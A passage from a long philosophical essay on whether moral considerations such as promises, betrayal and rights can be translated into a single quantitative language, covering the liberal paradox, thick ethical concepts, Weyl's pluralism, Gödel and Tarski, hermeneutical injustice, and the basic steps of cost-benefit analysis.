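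Chang's simplest example of such a theory ranks states by welfare and uses fairness only to break exact ties. It never violates the Pareto principle, and the proof does not apply to it because even the smallest gain in welfare can reverse its ranking of two states. But it has the same structure as the council's ranking of floor areas and playgrounds, so no single number can represent it if welfare varies continuously and can be produced fairly or unfairly at every level.

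### Whether unanimity should always win

If all forty households would rather have the money, the council can respect that by asking them to release it from its promise. If they agree, it betrays nobody. If the council instead works out that they would prefer the money and breaks its word without asking, they have not released it, and they could reasonably complain even if it was right about their preferences. So what everyone prefers can differ from what everyone has agreed to, and the Pareto principle covers only preferences.

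Sen had already challenged the principle in 1970, in an argument now called the liberal paradox. A prude and a lewd person have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the lewd person enjoy it. The lewd person would like to read it, but would enjoy the prude's discomfort even more. Three judgments then seem reasonable:

- It is better that the lewd person reads the book than that nobody does, because what the lewd person reads is nobody else's business.
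- It is better that nobody reads it than that the prude does, for the same reason.
- It is better that the prude reads it than that the lewd person does, because both of them prefer this.

These form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them. Sen concluded that the Pareto principle can't be a universal rule, although he granted that there is "something very central" in the idea that a community shouldn't reject what all its members prefer. Robert Nozick concluded instead that rights aren't part of the ranking. People exercise their rights first, which settles some features of the world, and the social ranking applies only to the remaining choices. On Nozick's view, a quantitative language could rank those choices but wouldn't need to include rights.

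Chang solves the problem by letting people waive their rights. The prude can agree to read the book if the lewd person agrees not to, and since both prefer this, a liberal has no reason to stop them. But whether it is better for the prude to read the book or for nobody to read it then depends on whether a third option, the lewd person reading it, is available. If the lewd person can't read the language the book is in, the prude has nothing to gain from a bargain, and it is better that nobody reads it. If the lewd person can read it, the prude has a reason to agree, and it is better that the prude reads it. Kaplow and Shavell call this kind of dependence absurd. It seems less absurd in a bargain, where what people will give up depends on what will happen if they refuse.

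The cycle also disappears if the Pareto principle counts only what each person wants to read themselves. Then nobody prefers that the prude reads the book. Chang rejects this solution because he thinks unanimous preferences deserve respect even when they concern other people's lives. When people disagree, however, he would exclude preferences about other people's lives. Bernard Williams described a majority so prejudiced that the mere presence of a small minority distresses them, and pointed out that a utilitarian sum might favour removing the minority. R. M. Hare replied that no real persecutors have desires strong enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. Chang answers that the desires needn't be strong if there are enough persecutors. If each victim loses 1,000 units and each persecutor gains one, the sum favours removal once there are more than 1,000 persecutors for every victim.

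Someone who wants to add up utilities must therefore first decide which satisfactions count as part of a person's good. Harsanyi thought that social utility should use people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned with the greatest possible care. This excludes preferences that rest on mistakes, but a bigot might keep his prejudices even when well informed. A council can satisfy all three of Harsanyi's conditions whether or not it counts the bigot's pleasure.

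The theorems give people who disagree about fairness, equality or rights a precise list of axioms to argue over and show what each position has to give up, but they don't provide a neutral way to settle the disagreement. An analyst who tells the tenants that their complaint must show up in the welfare figures or not count at all is relying on the Pareto principle and on continuity, and the tenants may reject either. The analyst can't defend the Pareto principle to them just by pointing to the extra £1 each, because the tenants know they would be better off with it and still think the council should keep its word. The two sides would have to argue about what a promise is and who can release the council from one.

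## Words that describe and judge at once

Tenants arguing about what a promise is would soon ask whether the council had betrayed them, and the analyst would need to know which acts count as betrayals. The analyst entered the broken promise as a cost of £2 million, but still had to ask a competent speaker of English, case by case, whether the entry applied. The analyst could stop asking if someone could write down that speaker's knowledge as a neutral test.

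"Betrayed" and "cruel" are thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. "Bad" and "wrong" are thin concepts, since a person who learns only that an act was wrong knows almost nothing else about it. Williams introduced these labels in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) and described thick concepts as both "world-guided" and "action-guiding", meaning that the facts can show that someone has misapplied such a concept, and that when it does apply, somebody usually has a reason to act. Bedke (2014), in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty*, gives the example of "deftly", which is praise but would misdescribe a clumsy analysis. Eklund (2011), in *What are Thick Concepts?*, lists "treachery" and "promise" among the concepts that philosophers have counted as thick, which means that much of the tenants' complaint is in this vocabulary.

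### The separation thesis

According to the separation thesis, every thick concept consists of a neutral description and a thin evaluation. In the simplest version, to call an act cruel is to say that it causes great suffering and is bad for that reason. Williams, who rejected the thesis, compared the evaluation on this view to a flag attached to the description.

A quantitative metalanguage needs something like the thesis that a word such as "betrayal" can be split into a neutral description and a judgment. The analyst would use the description to decide when to record a betrayal, and would replace the judgment "bad" with a number, perhaps minus £2 million. Utility theory also allows the analyst to write "the council betrayed the tenants" into the description of an outcome. But the tenants' word would then remain untranslated, and whoever did the sums would still need help from someone who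 knew how to use it.

### The argument from the next case

The best-known argument against the thesis comes from the philosopher John McDowell, and Williams took it up. McDowell imagines an outsider trying to learn a moral word from the people of a close-knit community. Applied to "cruel", the argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out in general form, runs as follows:

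1. If "cruel" consists of a neutral description that fits all and only the cruel acts, plus a condemnation, then an outsider could learn to pick out those acts from the description alone, without understanding why anyone condemns them.
2. No outsider could do this. To apply "cruel" correctly to new cases, a person has to understand what the people who use the word object to.
3. Therefore "cruel" does not consist of such a description plus a condemnation.

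The second premise doesn't require the outsider to agree with the community. Williams thought an outsider could predict how people would use a word without sharing their values, as long as the outsider could imagine why the word mattered to them.

The variety of cases supports this premise. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen cites Margaret Little's examples. A person might be cruel by kicking a dog, making fun of someone who is easily hurt, or forgetting a friend when sending out party invitations, but a doctor who causes pain with a spinal tap is not cruel. Hilary Putnam pointed out that surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain without being cruel, and that someone who corrupts a young person to stop them fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels pain. An outsider who had learned "cruel" as "causes great suffering" would get both of Putnam's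 cases wrong. Betrayal varies too. A council that delivered forty flats exactly as promised, but kept quiet about the sewage works next door, might have betrayed its tenants without breaking its word.

McDowell's explanation is that the cases may share no pattern that anyone could see in neutral terms, an idea philosophers call shapelessness. McDowell accepted supervenience, the principle that two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some neutral respect, but he denied that this guarantees a pattern. Someone who lacked the concept of cruelty could read a list of every cruel act, described in full neutral detail, and might still find nothing to show why those acts were on the list and others weren't.

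### Someone who rejects the word

Any account of thick concepts also has to explain how people treat words when they reject the values those words express. Suppose a resident complains to the council that a carnival float is lewd. Nadia, the councillor who handles the complaint, sees nothing wrong with sexual display. She won't call the float lewd, but she is also reluctant to say it isn't, or to ask a colleague whether it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same reluctance in people who object to the word "chaste". Nadia can still predict fairly well which floats the resident will complain about next year.

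Williams's own view fits Nadia's position quite well. He imagined a school where, by convention, only members may call a certain building "Weeds". An outsider can't properly say that Robertson is at Weeds, but can say that a pupil who said so spoke truly. Nadia might likewise grant that the resident's complaint is true while refusing to make it herself. She can do this only if "lewd" doesn't imply "wrong". Williams saw no need to assume that people who use such words are also making a general judgment like "wrong".

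The utilitarian R. M. Hare defended the simple form of the separation thesis. On his account, "lewd" might mean "involving overt sexual display" and also express condemnation. Nadia can then accept the description and refuse the condemnation, perhaps by putting the word in inverted commas. This is an advantage over Philippa Foot's view of "rude". Foot argued that anyone who agrees that an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect must also agree that it is rude, and so must condemn it. By the same reasoning, Nadia would have to condemn the float once she agreed that it involved overt sexual display, and she doesn't have to.

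Hare's account explains less well how she predicts the complaints. The resident has never objected to the nude statues in the museum or to the tango competition, so "overt sexual display" picks out the wrong cases. Debbie Roberts, in *Shapelessness and the Thick* (2011), finds that McDowell's argument, as later writers use it, succeeds against Hare. Hare held that anyone who judges an act good or bad for certain neutral features must judge every other act with those features the same way. A neutral term for those features would then cover the same cases as the thick word, and an outsider could learn which cases those are.

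Simon Blackburn separates the description from the attitude but lets the attitude affect which cases the word covers. He imagines people who say "fat" with a sneer. They may not apply the word to Pavarotti, who was fat, because they admire him too much to feel contempt. The resident may exempt the museum's statues for a similar reason. As Roberts points out, this reply works only if nobody can list the exceptions in advance. If someone could, they could add the list to the description, and an outsider could learn the longer description without sneering. So Blackburn can keep the separation thesis, but an analyst who relies on his version still has no test for when the word applies.

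Blackburn also thinks that people need the separation to criticise each other's values. He objects to men who call women "cute" because they admire an infantile, unthreatening appearance, and says nobody could make this criticism without distinguishing the appearance from the admiration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests an answer for his opponents. A critic can say that looking infantile and unthreatening doesn't merit admiration in an adult, and this doesn't require a neutral description that fits every use of "cute".

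### Leaving the description unfinished

McDowell's first premise concerns descriptions that determine, in every case, whether a concept applies. In *From thick to thin*, Elstein and Hurka (2009) accept that applying the important thick concepts requires making evaluations, but argue that this is compatible with the separation thesis. They propose two kinds of analysis.

In one kind of analysis, the neutral part of a word's meaning specifies only what kind of feature matters. An egalitarian thinks just distributions are equal, and an opponent thinks they reward merit. If each had built their own standard into the word "just", they would mean different things by it. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, both mean that a distribution is good because of some feature of the way it shares things out, and they disagree about which feature that is. Elstein and Hurka analyse "lewd" in the same way, adapting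 a proposal by Allan Gibbard. To call an act lewd is to say that it is wrong because it goes beyond the limits on sexual display, but the meaning of the word doesn't fix where those limits are.

The other kind of analysis puts a second evaluation inside the description. Courage involves accepting harm for something good enough to be worth the harm. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because they were defending Greek civilisation, whereas someone who resists a robber demanding "a nickel or your life" is foolhardy. Cruelty involves causing something bad while wanting it or being indifferent to it. This account of cruelty deals with both of Putnam's cases, because the surgeons neither wanted the pain nor were indifferent to it, and the loss of a great talent is bad even if it doesn't hurt.

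If Nadia is right that sexual display is never wrong as such, on this analysis nothing is lewd, and the resident's complaint is false. Nadia can still predict the complaints by finding out where the resident thinks the limits are. But it is harder to explain why she won't simply say the float isn't lewd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an explanation that Brent Kyle has suggested for "chaste". "Not happy" usually suggests "unhappy", and "not chaste" suggests "unchaste" in the same way. Asking whether someone is chaste suggests that the speaker thinks they might be. Nadia may similarly worry that if she says the float isn't lewd, people will think she accepts the resident's limits and believes the float stayed within them.

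An analysis of "betrayed" could combine both methods. An act might be a betrayal if it is bad in one respect, namely that it lets down someone who relied on the person acting, in a matter of real importance, without a good enough excuse. The analysis needs "in one respect" because someone can think that the council betrayed its tenants and was right to do so. "Real importance" and "good enough" are evaluations inside the description. A fire that destroys the flats is surely a good enough excuse. People would argue about whether a change of council is one, because that depends on how far a new council ought to honour an old one's promises.

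This would save the separation thesis, but it gives the analyst only half of a translation, because it explains "betrayed" in terms of "bad" and the analyst needs to explain it in terms of facts. Elstein and Hurka themselves say that if nobody can state rules for what is good or bad, nobody can state rules for thick concepts either, though the separation thesis could still be true.

A utilitarian can put a theory of what is bad into the analysis, but this may change which acts the word covers. Elstein and Hurka describe an employee who sacrifices her career to make a purely symbolic protest against something her company did. People who value symbolic acts may call her courageous, and people who count only benefits will call her foolhardy. A similar disagreement would arise over the council that breaks its promise but pays enough compensation to leave everyone exactly as well off. If only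 welfare counts, the council has let nobody down in a matter of importance, so it has betrayed nobody. The tenants think it has betrayed them, and an analyst who overrules them is no longer translating their word.

### Moving the judgment out of the meaning

All these replies except Blackburn's assume that the condemnation is part of what a thick word means. Kyle notes in *Review of The Lewd, the Rude, and the Nasty* that arguments about thick concepts often depend on this assumption, which Väyrynen rejects. On Väyrynen's view, people who call a float lewd mainly make a claim about the float. They also convey that lewd things are bad, but only as background that speakers normally take for granted.

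Background assumptions usually remain when a sentence is negated or turned into a question. Someone who says "I don't regret joining the party" takes it for granted that they joined, and so does someone who asks "Do you regret joining the party?" This explains why Nadia avoids "lewd" in every kind of sentence, and it needs only one mechanism, whereas Kyle needs two. It also accounts for one of Eklund's examples, in which someone complains that a carnival wasn't lewd and hopes it will be next year. On this view, the resident's complaint may well be true, and Nadia objects only to what the resident takes for granted.

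The main evidence against Väyrynen is that some denials sound contradictory. It is very odd to say that making fun of an insecure person is "cruel and not bad in any way for it". Speakers can usually take back something they only hinted at. For example, someone who answers an invitation by saying that they have to work can add that they may come anyway. But it sounds wrong to call an act selfish and add that this doesn't imply it is bad in any way, and experiments by Willemsen and Reuter (2021) support that impression. Väyrynen answers that a background assumption is harder to withdraw than a hint, though people can still suspend it indirectly, as the disappointed carnival-goer does. Speakers differ on which sentences sound natural, so the linguistic evidence hasn't settled the dispute.

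If Väyrynen is right, the analyst can remove the condemnation from "betrayed" without changing what the word means. But he thinks thick words can rarely be paraphrased in neutral terms, even roughly, partly because the standards for applying them vary with context. A remark that is rude in a courtroom may be polite in a pub. He also allows that a word's meaning may still include evaluations such as "good enough" after the overall condemnation is removed.

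### A definition and a function

Two conclusions might follow from McDowell's argument. One is that thick concepts have no short neutral definition. The other is that no rule, however long, can identify the cases a thick concept covers, such as betrayals, from complete neutral descriptions of acts and their circumstances.

The evidence for the first conclusion is good. Simple definitions keep failing on cases like Putnam's, and the analyses that handle those cases reintroduce evaluations. But Väyrynen points out that non-evaluative words such as "painful", "horse" and "red" are also notoriously hard to define without using the word itself or a near-synonym. So the lack of a definition doesn't show that value words are independent of the facts in any special way.

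The second conclusion needs much more support. An outsider might fail to learn "cruel" even if it has a neutral pattern, because the pattern is too complicated to notice. The pattern also doesn't have to be part of the word's meaning. Water is H₂O, though nobody could work that out just by understanding the word "water". Väyrynen finds no direct argument in the literature that thick concepts lack any neutral pattern. McDowell argued only that supervenience leaves this possibility open.

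Taken literally, the second conclusion is inconsistent with supervenience. Supervenience implies that if two acts are alike in every neutral respect, either both are betrayals or neither is. Each complete neutral description therefore has a single verdict, which means there is a function from descriptions to verdicts. (Borderline cases could have a third verdict.) McDowell accepted supervenience, so his argument can't show that no such function exists. He can still say that the function might be no better than an endless list.

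In an example from Jackson, Pettit and Smith's *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), someone hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. They then learn that breaking the promise saved a life, and judge it right. When they learn that many more people died because of the breach, they judge it wrong again. Each new neutral fact changes the verdict, which makes a short rule unlikely but also suggests that the verdicts depend on the facts in some orderly way. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that shapelessness conflicts with the platitude that words apply to things because of how those things are. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) offers a limited defence of shapelessness against this objection.

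How people learn these words also counts against an endless list. Children hear "betrayed" applied to a fairly small number of cases and grow up agreeing with other speakers about most new ones. McDowell's supporters can reply that children learn what it is like to rely on someone and be let down, and that this concern unites the cases. They are probably right, but if people who share the concern respond to the same facts in much the same way, it should be possible to at least approximate the regularities in their responses.

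An analyst could try this by collecting speakers' verdicts on thousands of cases and fitting a statistical model to them, much as designers of AI systems train reward functions on human judgments. The model might do well on similar cases, but it would still depend on people who use the word to supply examples and catch errors, and it would copy any mistakes that most of them made. Even a model that matched competent speakers on every new case, as a same-meaning translation must, could leave out the grounds that a same-reason translation has to keep. It could classify the sale of the site as a betrayal without identifying the reason, which was that the tenants had moved out because the council gave its word.

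## Whether every language is incomplete

A statistical model fitted to speakers' value judgments could at best learn the vocabulary those speakers have now. If they have no word for some wrong, the model won't have one either. Some critics of a quantitative metalanguage generalise this point, arguing that every value language leaves something out, so no single language, numerical or otherwise, could replace all the others.

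The claim is that every value language is unable to express some consideration that matters to a decision. That consideration may differ from language to language, so the claim doesn't imply that any consideration is beyond all of them. The claim is also stronger than saying that no language is best for every purpose. Programmers prefer one general-purpose language for websites and another for statistics, even though both can compute the same functions.

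### Weyl's pluralism

Weyl (2022), in *Why I Am a Pluralist*, most directly defends the weaker claim. He denies that any "single rational logic" can pick out the best way to organise society. He leaves open whether some thoughts are unthinkable in some languages, and says only that some languages suit certain thoughts better. He also doubts that anyone could design an ideal language. Existing attempts to define one leave out things like ease of pronunciation, searching through all possible languages would take far too much computation, and the best language would depend on the context. These are good reasons to expect several languages to survive, but a language can be less than ideal and still be able to express everything.

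Weyl had put the case more sharply a few years earlier in an interview, *Glen Weyl on radical institutional reforms* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), where he criticised the rationalist community, a movement that tries to improve people's reasoning. He said that people who cut themselves off from knowledge gained by other methods are "missing most of the relevant information", and compared them to a club of Esperanto speakers who spend their time complaining, in Esperanto, that nobody else speaks it. He made a similar complaint about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. In what he admitted was a caricature, he objected to a small group with "exclusive access to the truth" directing large sums of money without much feedback from others.

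These are claims about where knowledge is found, not about what a language can express. Wiblin asked Weyl whether he wanted to spread power on principle or because ordinary people know useful things, and Weyl chose the second. In one of his examples, taken from the urban writer Jane Jacobs, planners who wanted tidy grids and zones overlooked that cafés and busy pavements make streets safer by keeping people watching them. Weyl granted that science can take such facts into account, but said it usually leaves some out. The planners had words for cafés and pavements, and could have learned what they were missing by asking the residents. Wiblin replied that the same standardising approach had produced vaccination programmes, modern agriculture and the census. Weyl accepted that scientific knowledge has economies of scale, and that local knowledge matters less for preventing rare catastrophes.

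The 2022 essay also gives a statistical argument for pluralism. Weyl thinks a view deserves more confidence when people from very different groups share it, because their mistakes are less likely to coincide. Suppose an accountant, a lawyer and a tenants' organiser each wrongly condemn one in five acceptable sales. If their errors are independent, all three will condemn the same acceptable sale less than one time in a hundred. If they all use the same spreadsheet and share its errors, they will do so one time in five. This is a reason to keep several value languages in use even if each could be translated into the others.

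Weyl still wants groups to share "widely acceptable formalisms" for settling their dealings with one another. One mechanism he discusses is quadratic voting, in which people spend credits on votes and the number of credits needed rises with the square of the number of votes. One credit from each of 1,000 people then counts for as much as a million credits from one person. These numbers measure support for a decision, so a tenant can vote against the sale because it is a betrayal, without translating that reason into money. But a tenant who thinks the neighbours shouldn't vote on the council's promise won't regard the procedure as neutral.

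Weyl does not treat his own case as untranslatable either. In *Glen Weyl on Pluralism, Radical Markets, and Social Technology*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview from shortly before the essay came out, he said that there are "many different ways of knowing". One of the hosts suggested that his criticism of effective altruism was compatible with caring only about consequences, since a movement that produced more practical ideas would do more good. Weyl agreed that he could justify it in those terms, and added that communities with other moral practices might produce better ideas even by that standard. A consequentialist could accept this and support those communities, much as Mill wanted people to follow ordinary moral rules, but the consequentialist would still depend on people who think in other terms.

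### Four meanings of "incomplete"

The stronger claim, that every language must leave something out, gains much of its appeal from an ambiguity. "Incomplete" can mean at least four things:

- A theory is incomplete if it can neither prove nor refute some statement in its own language.
- A language is incomplete if it can't define truth for its own sentences.
- A vocabulary is incomplete if it lacks a concept that people will later need.
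- A model is incomplete if its makers left something out on purpose.

Deliberate omissions are the easiest to deal with. Weyl points out that economists who study public finance usually assume away market power, while those who study the organisation of industries assume away inequality. Both groups know what inequality and market power are, and could add them back by making their models more complicated. The omissions therefore don't show that economists lack the means to describe what they left out. They do harm when people forget about them, which is a theme of Weyl's writing against technocracy.

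### What Gödel and Tarski proved

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that some formal systems are incomplete in a way nobody can repair. A formal system consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving statements from them. Any consistent formal system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic has a statement in its own language that it can neither prove nor refute. Roughly, Gödel's method produces a statement about whole numbers that is true exactly when the system has no proof of it. If the system proved the statement, the statement would be false. So if the system proves only truths, the statement is true and the system can't prove it.

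Some people draw much wider lessons from this. Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, quotes the logician Juliette Kennedy as saying that when people try to master concepts in mathematics or "in any other domain, we will always fail". That may be true, but it doesn't follow from Gödel's theorem, which concerns statements that a system can express but can't prove. The tenants complain that a table of costs can't even express how the council betrayed them.

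The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that, even within mathematics, the theorem doesn't show that any truth is unprovable by every method, because a statement that one system can't prove is always provable in another, if only one that adds it as an axiom. The logician Rachael Alvir makes a similar point to Wolchover, and thinks the theorems show that mathematics is wider than any one system. The theorem also doesn't apply to some substantial theories. Tarski proved that the elementary theory of the real numbers, with both addition and multiplication, is complete. An analyst who weights costs and benefits and adds them up can do the sums within that theory. The arithmetic of a cost-benefit table can therefore be complete in Gödel's sense even if the table has no entry for a broken promise.

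Tarski's theorem about truth places a very specific limit on what a language can express. Tarski required a definition of truth to imply, for each sentence of a language, a statement such as "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". A sufficiently rich language can't do this for its own sentences without contradicting itself, because of the paradox of the sentence that denies its own truth. A metalanguage that defines truth for such a language has to be, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "essentially stronger" than the language it describes.

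Tarski's result does not rule out a universal value language. Someone might argue that it does, because cost-benefit analysis is itself a value language, so a metalanguage for all value languages would have to be stronger than itself, which is impossible. But this argument confuses translating a language with defining truth for it. A person can translate "La neige est blanche" as "Snow is white" without defining truth for French, and any language translates into itself. Tarski's proof leaves open that one language could have a counterpart for every sentence about promises, rights and costs, and lack only a definition of its own truth.

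Tarski required a metalanguage to be richer than the language it describes, which counts against calling a language of numbers a metalanguage. A vocabulary of costs and benefits is supposed to be useful because it contains much less than ordinary English.

Logicians can interpret one theory in another by matching the sentences of the first with sentences of the second, but this preserves very little meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a simple theory of ancestors can be interpreted in arithmetic. For instance, "is an ancestor of" might become "is smaller than". The principle that an ancestor's ancestor is an ancestor then becomes the principle that if one number is smaller than a second, and the second is smaller than a third, the first is smaller than the third. Every theorem of the simple theory becomes a theorem of arithmetic, but the new theorems are about numbers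 rather than people. Similarly, a utility function can reproduce the structure of a ranking without preserving what the ranking was about.

### Concepts that people didn't have

The best evidence that value languages are incomplete comes from history. In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker tells the story of Carmita Wood, who worked in a physics department at Cornell University. A senior professor repeatedly molested her. The stress made her ill, and she left after failing to get a transfer. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had to explain why she had left. She cited personal reasons, and the officials turned her down. In 1975 she met a group of women who discovered that they had all had similar experiences. They decided to campaign, and needed a name for what they were campaigning against. They considered "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion"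 before someone suggested "sexual harassment".

Fricker calls what Wood suffered before then a hermeneutical injustice. People suffer it when they can't make an important experience understood because groups like theirs have had too little influence on the concepts that everyone shares. English already had words for everything the professor did, so Wood could have described each incident. But she lacked a concept that connected those incidents with other women's, distinguished them from flirting, and gave an official a recognised reason to pay her claim. A logician would mean something stronger by saying that a language can't express something, but the lack of this concept was enough to keep Wood from getting the benefit.

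A defender of cost-benefit analysis could answer that data can sometimes reveal a harm before anyone has named it. If women left certain offices, or demanded higher pay to stay in them, an economist could have estimated the cost from employment records alone. This is an advantage of working from people's choices. But the estimate would lump harassment together with draughty rooms and long commutes, and would miss women who couldn't afford to leave. The economist would also need some idea of what the women were avoiding before recommending a rule against it.

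New moral ideas can do more than name an existing experience. *The Unimagined Good*, by the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen (2026), describes new moral primitives, basic ideas from which people can build others. One example comes from the bishop Gregory of Nyssa, who in 379 gave the first known sermon to condemn slavery outright. Earlier writers had urged masters to treat slaves humanely, but Gregory argued that nobody could own a being made in God's image. Another example is "turn the other cheek". Nielsen says that until someone thought of it, people couldn't imagine responding to injury this way, so they weren't declining to do it. He contrasts discovering such ideas with choosing the best of the options people already know, and thinks effective altruists concentrate too much on choosing among known options.

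His examples show that whole societies can fail to think of something important, but not that their languages prevented them from saying it. Gregory preached in the Greek that slave owners spoke, and argued from scripture that many of them accepted. As Nielsen says, new moral ideas arise partly out of existing frameworks. A utilitarian could therefore say that Gregory discovered a new fact about value, which anyone could include in the sum.

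Quantitative language can also produce new moral ideas. Nielsen describes Zell Kravinsky, a businessman who read that about 1 in 4,000 kidney donors die from the operation. Kravinsky concluded that refusing a kidney to a stranger who would otherwise die meant valuing his own life 4,000 times as highly as the stranger's, and he donated one in 2003. The calculation leaves out pain, the risk of later illness and the effect on the donor's family (Kravinsky's wife was furious). But it gave people a new argument about what they owe to strangers, which they could dispute by pointing out what it left out.

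### Whether a language can resist translation

One language may lack a concept that another has, but Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of two languages with no possible translation between them makes no sense. Observers have no reason to think that strangers are speaking a language, and not just making noises, unless they can work out what some of the strangers' sentences mean, which is to begin translating them. Evidence that nothing the strangers said could be translated would therefore also be evidence that they weren't speaking a language. Someone might object that the strangers' sentences could be true even if nobody else could ever translate them. Davidson replied that we have no understanding of truth in a language apart from translation. He relied on Tarski's pattern, which explains truth for another language by pairing each of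 its sentences with a translation.

Davidson also doubted that partial failures of translation could establish a difference in concepts. To begin working out what speakers mean, an interpreter has to assume that they share most of the interpreter's beliefs. The interpreter can often attribute any remaining disagreement either to different beliefs or to different concepts. Suppose the developer says that the council didn't betray the tenants because its promise was never in writing. The developer may mean something different by "betray", or may have a different view about which promises count. Davidson thought there may be no clear answer as to which explanation is right in such cases.

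In his 1988 book *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?*, Alasdair MacIntyre accepted that rival moral traditions overlap, but argued that each can contain things that can't be expressed in the other. People discover where translation fails by learning the other tradition's language as a "second first language". They learn it as a child would, by living among its speakers and without matching each phrase to one they already know. One of his examples is the city that Irish Catholics called Doire Columcille and English Protestant settlers called Londonderry. Each name belongs to a story about whose city it is. A translator can explain both stories in a footnote, but anyone who uses either name in the ordinary way takes a side.

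MacIntyre's example of a bilingual speaker answers Davidson's demand for evidence. The speaker knows that the other tradition has a language because they speak it, and they can know that a sentence has no equivalent without first translating it. But they could still be wrong that the first language has no equivalent, and a footnote that explains the difference does at least part of what a translation does. The footnote may tell readers when and why each community uses its name. That comes close to a translation that preserves the name's meaning, though it doesn't let anyone use the name without the commitment that goes with it.

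MacIntyre thought that traditions can still be criticized. A tradition can face a problem that it can't solve by its own standards, and its members may find that a rival tradition explains both the problem and their failure to solve it. They then have reason to think the rival is right, even though the two traditions share no neutral language.

Davidson's argument gives little support to the idea of a quantitative metalanguage, even if it is sound. It concerns whether speakers of one full human language could interpret speakers of another. Such speakers have words like "promise", "excuse" and "betrayal", and they can add new ones as they go. It doesn't follow that they could interpret others using only a small part of their language, such as its words for prices and quantities. Someone who can translate any French novel into English couldn't do so using only the vocabulary of a weather forecast.

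In *Ethics After Babel*, also from 1988, Jeffrey Stout took a position between Davidson and MacIntyre. He accepted that one moral language may at a given time be unable to express something in another, but saw no reason for this to be permanent, because speakers can enrich their language until it can. He also argued that people from different traditions can reason together without a moral Esperanto, by starting with whatever they share and extending it as they argue.

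Each moral theory, like a language, makes some features of a situation easier to notice. Jason Brennan argues that no single theory deals adequately with every moral problem, and that people can use different theories for different purposes. But unlike two languages, which can usually express the same judgment, two theories may imply opposite judgments about the same act. Someone who uses several theories therefore has to make a moral decision about which to follow when they conflict. Derek Parfit hoped to avoid such conflicts by showing that Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists, properly understood, were "climbing the same mountain on different sides". If he was right, their theories might turn out to be different ways of stating one theory.

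### Adding the missing term

Defenders of a quantitative metalanguage can use Stout's point about enrichment to reply to every example in this debate. To point out a gap, a critic has to say what is missing, and the analyst can then add a term for it. If the table has no columns for betrayals or sexual harassment, the analyst can add them and give each instance a weight.

The critic can answer that the new term comes from another language. The analyst borrowed "betrayal" from the tenants, along with their knowledge of when to use it, rather than deriving it from costs and benefits. Borrowing isn't a fault in itself, and English took "rendezvous" from French. But English speakers don't claim that French was translatable into English all along, whereas proponents of a quantitative metalanguage claim that it can already express what matters in other value languages.

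A defender of a single quantitative language must therefore choose between a fixed vocabulary and an open one. If the vocabulary is fixed, for example to market prices and willingness to pay, the claim can be tested, and critics have found some counterexamples. If it is open, the analyst can fill any gap a critic notices by adding a term, but the language then includes the other value languages instead of replacing them. Its numbers only weigh considerations that people have described in other words. This may still be useful because it makes trade-offs explicit, but someone who believes in many separate values could accept it too.

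Adding a term also leaves open how to use it. Mathematicians face a similar choice over the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. As Wolchover explains, the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute it. Logicians can add one axiom that makes it provable or another that makes it refutable, and they disagree about which to add. An analyst who adds "betrayal" must likewise decide whether a change of council excuses a broken promise and how much weight a betrayal should have, because the old columns don't settle either question.

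The reply also works only for gaps that someone has noticed. In 1970 no critic could have told an economist to add a column for sexual harassment, because nobody had the term. Wood and the other women found it by comparing experiences that most officials knew nothing about. Nielsen similarly thinks that moral discoveries often come from long, close contact with a problem or from new technology. Few people could ask whether to give a kidney to a stranger until drugs and easier surgery made it practical. An analyst can't list these concepts in advance, but can leave room for them and consult people likely to discover them.

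The languages of rights and honour have similar gaps, and people who use those languages borrow from economists. A tribunal deciding whether the council had a good enough excuse may need to know how likely a fire was and how much it would have cost to prevent, and the language of promises doesn't supply those figures. So the gaps in a quantitative language are no reason to prefer a language without numbers.

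None of this proves that every possible value language must be incomplete. Gödel's method can take any suitable formal system and produce a statement that the system can neither prove nor disprove. If that statement is added as an axiom, the method applies again to the new system. Nobody has a comparable method that takes any value language and produces a consideration it can't express. Value languages have repeatedly turned out to lack concepts people needed, so it is reasonable to expect that present ones do too, but this history doesn't rule out a future language that has them all.

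Filling the gaps doesn't necessarily unite the languages either. Weyl observes that when researchers combine two fields, they usually create a third without replacing the original two. For example, behavioural economists took ideas from psychology about how people actually make decisions, and universities now teach behavioural economics alongside economics and psychology.

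## Cost-benefit analysis as a common language for policy

Governments have to make rules without knowing whether every value judgment can be restated in one quantitative language. A single rule may affect people's health, their dignity and the profits of the firms that must obey it. Since 1981, US presidents have required federal agencies to set out the costs and benefits of their major rules, in money where possible. The agencies publish their calculations, so anyone can check how they translated considerations that people usually describe in other terms.

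### From effects to a total

A cost-benefit analysis has five steps:

1. List the rule's effects, compared with what would happen without it.
2. Price each effect by willingness to pay, using market prices, people's choices or surveys.
3. Discount future effects, so that a dollar next year counts for less than a dollar now.
4. Add up the benefits and subtract the costs.
5. Compare the result with the results for other options, including doing nothing.

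The discount rate can matter as much as the prices. A benefit of $1 million in 40 years is worth about $307,000 today at a rate of 3 per cent a year, but only about $67,000 at 7 per cent.

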